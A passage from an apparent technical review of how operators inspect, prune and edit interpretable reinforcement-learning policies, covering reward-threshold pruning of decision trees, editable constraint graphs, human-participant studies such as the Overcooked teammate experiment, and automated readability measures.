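4. Keep the change if the reward is high enough. Otherwise split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, and count the visits again.

Once no candidates remain, the software retries the nodes it failed to remove, and it stops when it cannot remove any of them. It records every accepted edit with the measured reward, so a reader can see which deletions lowered the reward.

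The minimum acceptable reward at step i is

R_min = min( max( Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ ), Γ )

Here Rᵢ₋₁ is the reward after the last accepted edit, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, each step may lose 5% of that, and the floor is 80% of it. Then Δ is 10, Φ is 160 and Γ is 190. After an edit that leaves the reward at 195, the next must reach 185. After one that leaves it at 165, the next must reach 160, because the floor limits the total loss from a series of edits. If a lucky run gives 210, the next edit must reach only 190, because Γ caps the requirement to keep such runs from making the test too strict.

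The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from this formula by taking the lower of Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ and Φ instead of the higher, so Φ would no longer act as a floor. In the example, a tree at 165 could drop to 155, then to 145, and so on. Anyone who reuses the method should follow the formula.

For LunarLanderContinuous, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, Ringer and Tokic give these results for selected steps:

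| Leaves | Reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the full tree's reward with about 3% of its leaves, and it did much better than the trees with 121 or 126 leaves. A pruning loop that stopped at the first run of poorly performing trees would have missed it. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without losing reward. In most environments, this pruning method also did better than limiting the tree's depth or cutting branches where one action dominated.

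Ringer and Tokic call their criterion a non-inferiority test, but it compares two averages without allowing for chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations between episodes, a typical standard deviation is about 120. Each tree would then need about 800 episodes for a difference of 12 points (5% of the full tree's reward) to equal two standard errors. With fewer episodes, some harmful edits will pass by chance, especially when the software tries hundreds of edits.

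Starting with the least visited nodes also puts emergency rules at risk. A branch that prevents a rare crash gets few visits, and the reward check protects it only if the emergency occurs during the test runs. Ringer and Tokic added the check because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. An operator could protect such branches by adding saved emergency states to the test.

For the Seaquest edit, the operator could require an increase in divers saved per game and set separate limits on the loss of points and lives. A reward threshold alone would be the wrong criterion, because the operator may accept a lower score in exchange for more rescues. Choosing the limits before seeing the results is better, because afterwards the operator may be tempted to choose ones that the edit happens to meet.

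### Requirements outside the policy

An operator may want to change what the agent is allowed to do without touching its policy at all. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose keeping requirements in a knowledge graph, a network of facts and relations that the agent consults at every step. The graph would hold three kinds of statement:

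- Applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, such as putting only dishwasher-safe items in the dishwasher.
- Hard constraints forbid actions, such as using a certain tool without a supervisor's approval.
- Preferences rank permitted actions, such as favouring those that save energy when the deadline is more than five minutes away.

Only the hard constraints are enforced. They act as a strict filter, or shield, on the agent's actions, so a new constraint takes effect at the next step. An applicability rule only guides the policy, so an operator who needs the agent to obey it has to turn it into a constraint.

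This would make some changes much easier. Someone who wants to ban a tool during maintenance could add one statement without knowing how the policy works, and the graph could record who changed what. But the graph would not show why the agent chose one permitted action over another. It also couldn't fix the Pong fault, where every action is legitimate but the agent relies on the wrong information. The Seaquest correction would be awkward to express as a constraint, because the only way to force the submarine up would be to forbid every other action.

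Preferences are less straightforward than the proposal suggests, because one of its two methods, subtracting a cost from the reward, would have no effect until training resumed. The other method adjusts the choice among permitted actions directly and would work at once. Constraints may also push the agent into situations it rarely met in training, for which Khandelwal and colleagues suggest a limited amount of further training. If two constraints together forbid every action, the proposal's formula gives no action.

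The proposal is a position paper without experiments. Earlier work on shields supports enforcing fixed safety rules, but nobody has yet tested an editable graph, constraints and preferences together. Khandelwal and colleagues propose measuring success immediately after an edit, the number of violations, and how quickly performance recovers with further training. They consider poor grounding a central risk.

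Gallego tested a related design in Craftax, in which a fixed part of the program handles navigation, memory and crafting, and an editable set of rules determines the strategy. A task might be to reach floor 1, return to the surface, collect six pieces of coal while always keeping at least two, and then reach floor 2. A filter blocks any action that would use the reserved coal. Coding agents wrote the software that turns task descriptions into rules. They developed it only on short tasks, but it also worked on longer ones without further adjustment. A separate monitor checks progress using the true state of the game rather than the program's own record of its success.

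## Studies with human participants

In most of the editing experiments so far, the people who changed the rules had also built the system. Studies with other participants can show whether an operator could do the same. In some, people predict an agent's next action, find a fault or make an edit, while in others they only rate how clear or trustworthy a policy seems. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone could correctly trace every move of the Pong program, for example, without noticing that one condition uses the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

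### Predicting what the agent will do

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2021 studies that offer some support for decision trees. In one, tree-based policies made it easier for people to work out what a model would do. In the other, trees made people more aware of what an AI teammate was doing.

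In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a neural agent to play Ms. Pac-Man and distilled it into a decision tree. They then tested whether 50 people could infer which action the tree would choose from numbers describing four game states. They recorded the participants' answers and the time taken, then asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

Charts show the participants' answers, times and ratings, but the text gives no average accuracy. Nobody did the same task with another kind of policy, so even high accuracy wouldn't show that people find trees easier than the alternatives.

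The published questions also don't fit the published tree. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader can't use them to follow the tree. Some of these values exceed 20,000, whereas the three values in the paper's worked example are all below 12. Perhaps the participants saw an earlier version of the tree, but the researchers don't explain the mismatch.

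Even with matching questions, this would mostly test whether participants can compare numbers. Feature 13 comes from a vision network, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such features have no explicit meaning. A participant can see that 6.81 is more than 0.81 without learning whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. The researchers also had a language model explain the tree's choices in prose, but its explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold. The printed tree also has only three levels, while the researchers measured performance with the full tree, so someone could follow the printed version perfectly and still predict the wrong action.

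The tree for landing a simulated spacecraft would have been a better choice for the study, because its features have names. One path fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and its rotation is below a threshold. A participant could predict the action and judge whether it makes sense.

### Predicting rules that one has edited

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether editing a model's rules helps people predict its output. The tasks were classification, not reinforcement learning. The AI judged incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five facts about each case. The 43 participants, mostly without technical training, were split into three groups. One could only read the rules, another could edit them by hand, and the third could also get suggestions from software called CoExplain. Each participant then predicted the AI's answer in 20 cases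 per task. The table shows how often participants predicted correctly when they could see the rules.

| Task | Reading only | Editing by hand | Editing with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House price | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

These differences are large, but the editors were predicting rules that they had written or helped to write. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Editors also did better before looking at the rules, with 81% to 89% correct, compared with 61% to 67% for readers.

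The experiment also created a deliberate mismatch between participants, who learned a guideline rule based on one part of the data, and the AI, which had learned from another part. Editors, unlike readers, could bring the AI's rules closer to the guideline. At the end, turning the readers' tree into the guideline would have taken an average of 13.7 changes, compared with 3.1 for trees edited by hand and 6.6 for trees edited with CoExplain. Part of the improvement therefore came from changing the AI to match what participants had learned.

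Operators might predict an agent better after editing its tree because the edited rules are easier to predict or because the act of editing helped them. A study could separate these effects by giving each edited tree to a second person who could only read it. If the second person predicted less well than the operator, editing would have helped. Either way, good predictions after an edit don't show that an operator understood the rules the agent had originally learned.

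### Finding a planted fault

Researchers can plant a fault in an agent and check whether participants find it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses driving agents that switch from one policy to another when a certain event occurs. In one version, the agent drives normally until the event and then tries to hit other cars. Participants with some knowledge of computer science had to identify the event. Some could search the agent's behavior by building queries from menus, while others watched a fixed summary of it. An earlier test of the same search tool, in *ASQ-IT* (2023), had only 13 participants, eight with the tool and five with the summary.

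Other researchers have given such tasks to people without technical training. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants saw two Space Invaders agents, with and without explanations, and had to decide which was flawed. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried to identify which features of an agent's surroundings had caused it to do something undesirable. The researchers randomly assigned 37 to receive explanations and 33 to receive none.

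Explanations can make people more confident without making them better at diagnosing or correcting an agent's failures. In *ACTER* (2024), participants saw car crashes caused by a driving agent, along with explanations of how different earlier actions could have changed the outcome. The explanations did not help non-experts with either task, but participants reported significantly higher confidence after seeing those that ACTER generated. The researchers note that the task required reasoning about long chains of events. Confidence without better diagnosis is dangerous in an operator, who may approve a faulty agent without testing it further.

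None of these studies gave participants the agent's rules, so their results may not apply to neuro-symbolic agents. But their designs would be easy to adapt. Researchers could give one group the Pong program with its faulty condition, show another group videos of the same agent, and ask both what would happen if the opponent stopped moving. The LazyEnemy tests already provide the correct answer. Some participants should also receive a program without the fault, since people who suspect every rule would otherwise score well.

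### Repairing an agent

In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), users diagnosed and repaired agents that played a Mario game. They could ask why an agent had taken an action, or why it hadn't taken another, and then change its policy. Only one user failed to fix a bug that stopped Mario from finishing the level. Users also fixed bugs the researchers hadn't asked them to fix. They spent 30 to 190 minutes on the system.

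The researchers also tried to fix the bugs by changing the reward and training eight new agents, which took three to seven hours each. Two of the new agents still had all the bugs, and the other six each had one left. Direct editing therefore compared well with retraining. But these users, like the researchers in the earlier editing experiments, knew in advance that there was something to fix.

### Editing an AI teammate

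Paleja and colleagues ran the fullest test of people editing a readable policy that an agent had learned from reward. They wanted AI teammates that adapt to human strategies. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a human player tried to save time by passing ingredients over a central counter. The AI teammate, which had learned a different strategy, stood still for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing.

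Two players in this game cook and deliver as many soups as they can in 200 time steps. The study used two layouts. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass each other items. In Optional Collaboration, each player can work alone, but the two can share ingredients to make mixed soups, which earn 50 points instead of 30.

The readable teammate chose actions with a decision tree. Its tests used 13 true-or-false features, such as what each player was holding and whether a pot was ready. Each leaf gave probabilities for whole tasks, such as fetching an onion, and a separate planner worked out the individual steps. The researchers trained trees with 256 leaves because small trees were harder to train. Software then removed tests that repeated an earlier test on the same path and branches that the agent could never reach. Participants therefore started with a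 tree of two leaves and one test in Forced Coordination, and three leaves and two tests in Optional Collaboration.

The 50 participants fell into five groups of ten:

| Group | Teammate | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The participant edited the tree and viewed the result |
| Automatic adaptation | Tree | Software trained the tree for five minutes with a model of the participant, who then viewed the result |
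| Viewing | Tree | The participant viewed the unchanged tree |
| Hidden tree | Same tree as the viewing group | The participant took a short break |
| Neural | Neural network | The participant took a short break |

Every participant played both layouts in random order, with four rounds in each, and tried to get the highest score in the last round. Participants in the editing group could add or remove tests, choose different features, and change the actions at the leaves or their probabilities. They had no time limit and could build a tree with up to 16 leaves. Their teammate didn't learn from reward between rounds, so these edits came after training.

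The teammates started at very different levels. With the simulated partners from training, they earned these average rewards:

| Layout | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315.22 | 403.16 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171.46 | 295.02 |

The neural teammate therefore had an advantage of 28% in the first layout and 72% in the second. Comparing the neural group with the editing group measures both this advantage and the effect of editing. The four groups with tree teammates all started with the same policy, so comparisons among them are fairer.

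### What the pairwise tests found

In Forced Coordination, the neural group's best scores were significantly higher than those of all four tree groups. The editing group did not score significantly higher than the other tree groups, and no group improved significantly from the first round to the last. But several people in the editing group beat the neural group's highest score in the third or fourth round, so some participants found very good edits.

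Editing helped more in Optional Collaboration. The editing group improved significantly over the four rounds, as did the group with automatic adaptation. In the last round, the neural group scored significantly higher than every tree group except the editing group, which had narrowed the gap despite starting with a much weaker policy.

Among the tree groups, however, participants who edited the tree scored significantly higher in the last round only than those who just viewed it, not than those with automatic adaptation or a hidden tree. Paleja and colleagues also looked at each participant's best score over the four rounds and again concluded that editing can improve on viewing alone. It would be strange if people who edited the tree could outperform those who just saw it but not those who never saw it. Chance is a likely reason for this pattern, because the groups were so small.

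Viewing the tree without editing it gave no measurable gain over having it hidden, but seeing rules could still help. With ten people per group, a simple comparison of two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. A tree with one or two tests also contains little that a player couldn't learn by watching the teammate.

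The small starting trees also limit what the editing result shows. A participant who expanded a tree from three leaves to 16 was writing a new policy more than correcting a learned one. The study is good evidence that some people can improve a weak, very simple policy through a visual editor. It doesn't test whether they could find one bad condition in a tree with hundreds of leaves. It also doesn't test whether their correction would persist through further training, because no group combined human edits with automatic adaptation.

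All the groups also scored well below what the game allowed. In Optional Collaboration, two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408, while two that worked separately scored 306. Paleja and colleagues found that no human team came close to 408.

### Edits followed by more training

Chen and colleagues combined human edits with further learning, but only for classifiers. Their system, CoExplain, converts the user's decision tree into an equivalent neural network, trains the network on labelled examples, and distils it back into a tree. It displays the new tree next to the user's own, and the user can accept all, some or none of the changes.

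Training minimises a sum of three terms:

total loss = error on the examples + λ_b × difference from the user's predictions + λ_t × difference from the user's tree structure

The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders. The higher they are, the closer the new tree stays to the user's. The user can also lock a threshold, such as an age of 40, and CoExplain then freezes the corresponding numbers in the network. In a milder mode, training adjusts only the thresholds, not the tree's structure.

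This saved a lot of work. Participants spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing with CoExplain, compared with 7.2 minutes by hand, and they accepted about 90% of its changes. It also recovered some of the accuracy that manual editing had cost:

| Group | Accuracy on the AI's original kind of data | Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Editing by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
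| Editing with CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% |

The edits were improvements if the guideline, rather than the original data, represents the real task. In that case, both kinds of editing helped a great deal. Otherwise, people made a good model worse, and CoExplain reversed about half of the decline. The experiment gave participants a guideline, so it doesn't show whether operators can tell when their own knowledge is better than the AI's.

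The side-by-side display would be useful for reinforcement learning, where training can undo an edit without the operator noticing. If training removed a condition, the operator could see this and restore or lock it. But Chen and colleagues trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, editing an agent's rules changes which situations it encounters and what rewards it receives, so the method might not work as well.

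### Ratings of clarity and trust

Kohler and colleagues accompanied INTERPRETER, the program-extraction method, with a survey that asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies from 0 to 10 for explainability, interpretability and trust. The policies were an INTERPRETER program, a NUDGE policy, INSIGHT's equations and a rule set from the researchers who discovered the Pong shortcut. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings on all three measures, with NUDGE second.

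The question about trust was about whether one can check that the policy selects the correct action for the correct reasons. This ability is important, but the survey only collected opinions about it. According to the instructions, participants didn't have to read the policies carefully, and nobody had to predict an action or find a fault.

The scale for this question was also confusing, because its upper end meant "I fully trust". Someone who could read a program well enough to see that it acted for the wrong reasons should rate their ability to check it high and their trust in it low, but the survey combined the two in one number. It also compared one policy per method, so the INTERPRETER program may have won because it was short. Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and suggest repeating it with people outside machine learning.

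The ratings in the cooking study followed performance more than readability. In Optional Collaboration, the editing group rated the teamwork as more fluent than the groups with a hidden tree or automatic adaptation did. But its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the neural group, who couldn't see their teammate's rules. Participants generally preferred teammates that scored well. In Forced Coordination, the ratings didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

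A high trust rating is useful only if the agent deserves it. An operator who misjudges how far to trust an agent will either miss faults or override good decisions. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites a review of 370 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and when the AI alone was better than the person. An operator who edits an already capable agent is in a similar position, which is another reason to test each edit before keeping it.

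### Expert and lay operators

Operators differ in how well they know the task and how well they read rules. In the cooking study, people who were more familiar with decision trees scored higher in the last round of Optional Collaboration and improved more over the four rounds. Experience with video games had no significant effect. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people with an engineering background may benefit more from readable models, and that natural language might suit others better.

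The analysis of last-round scores appears to include all 50 participants, but 20 of them never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees can't have helped them read or edit one. Familiarity may partly reflect something else, such as a habit of planning in steps. To test whether it helps with editing in particular, researchers would have to compare its effect in the editing group with its effect in the other groups, which would take more than ten people per group.

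Participants also disagreed strongly about the tree editor. Its average usability score was 58.25, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Some participants scored it above 75, which the researchers count as good, and others below 35, which they count as poor. The same editor could therefore work well for one operator and be nearly useless to another. All the participants were between 18 and 32 and had some college education, and most of the students were in engineering, so scores might vary more among operators in general.

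Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of participants' university subject, familiarity with the topic or experience with AI. Their trees used only four or five facts with familiar names, and participants got a short tutorial, which may have evened out such differences.

Participants had more trouble with numerical thresholds than with logic. In a preliminary study with 14 students, all of them built rules, but many didn't know where to set the cut-offs. One wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure was. In the main study, a pharmacy student accepted CoExplain's threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. People who don't know the usual values can't easily tell a good suggestion from a bad one. An operator of a reinforcement learning agent would have the same difficulty with a condition such as "Enemy.y <= 0.25", which requires knowing how the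 program scales the screen.

Students in the preliminary study also tended to prefer rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said that focusing on accuracy led to illogical choices. This preference could help an operator reject the Pong shortcut, but it could also lead them to delete a good rule that looks strange, such as the skull rule in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Run time and memory as substitutes for people

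In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two measurements that a computer can make without human participants, because studies with people are slow and expensive. They use the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort a person needs to work out that action, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

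A decision tree can be large but still quick to use. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests, so reading all of it takes a long time, but choosing any one action takes only six tests. In an ordinary neural network, every weight takes part in every decision, so the time needed to work through a decision grows with the network's size.

The researchers first rewrite each policy as plain Python with every operation written out, which they call unfolding. Without this step, a single command might run a large network through fast library code, and the measurements would not reflect the network's complexity. When they skipped unfolding, policies of the same type but very different sizes got nearly the same results.

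One study produced about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, by imitating trained networks. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by run time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The best compromise between readability and reward also varied by task, with a small network best for landing a spacecraft and a tree best for Pong.

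Kohler and colleagues argue that the measurements lead to similar conclusions to earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to understand than equations. But those studies were mainly about classifiers, and the 2025 work had no human participants. It supports using run time and size to compare many policies with little effort, for instance to choose a few for a human study, but it doesn't show how well a person would predict or correct any of them.

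Both measurements ignore what the numbers in a policy mean. One of the linear policies drives a car up a hill by computing three sums, such as

0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575

and choosing the action with the largest. A computer does this almost instantly. A person has to do six multiplications, and may still not know why speed counts for so much.

A less readable program can even score better on these measurements. Replacing the name Ball.y with b throughout the Pong program would shrink the file, so it would count as easier to read, although a newcomer would find it harder. The measurements also can't detect a wrong goal. Replacing Enemy.y with Ball.y in the faulty condition stopped the agent from depending on its opponent, but that edit makes the program only one byte shorter and should leave its run time practically unchanged.
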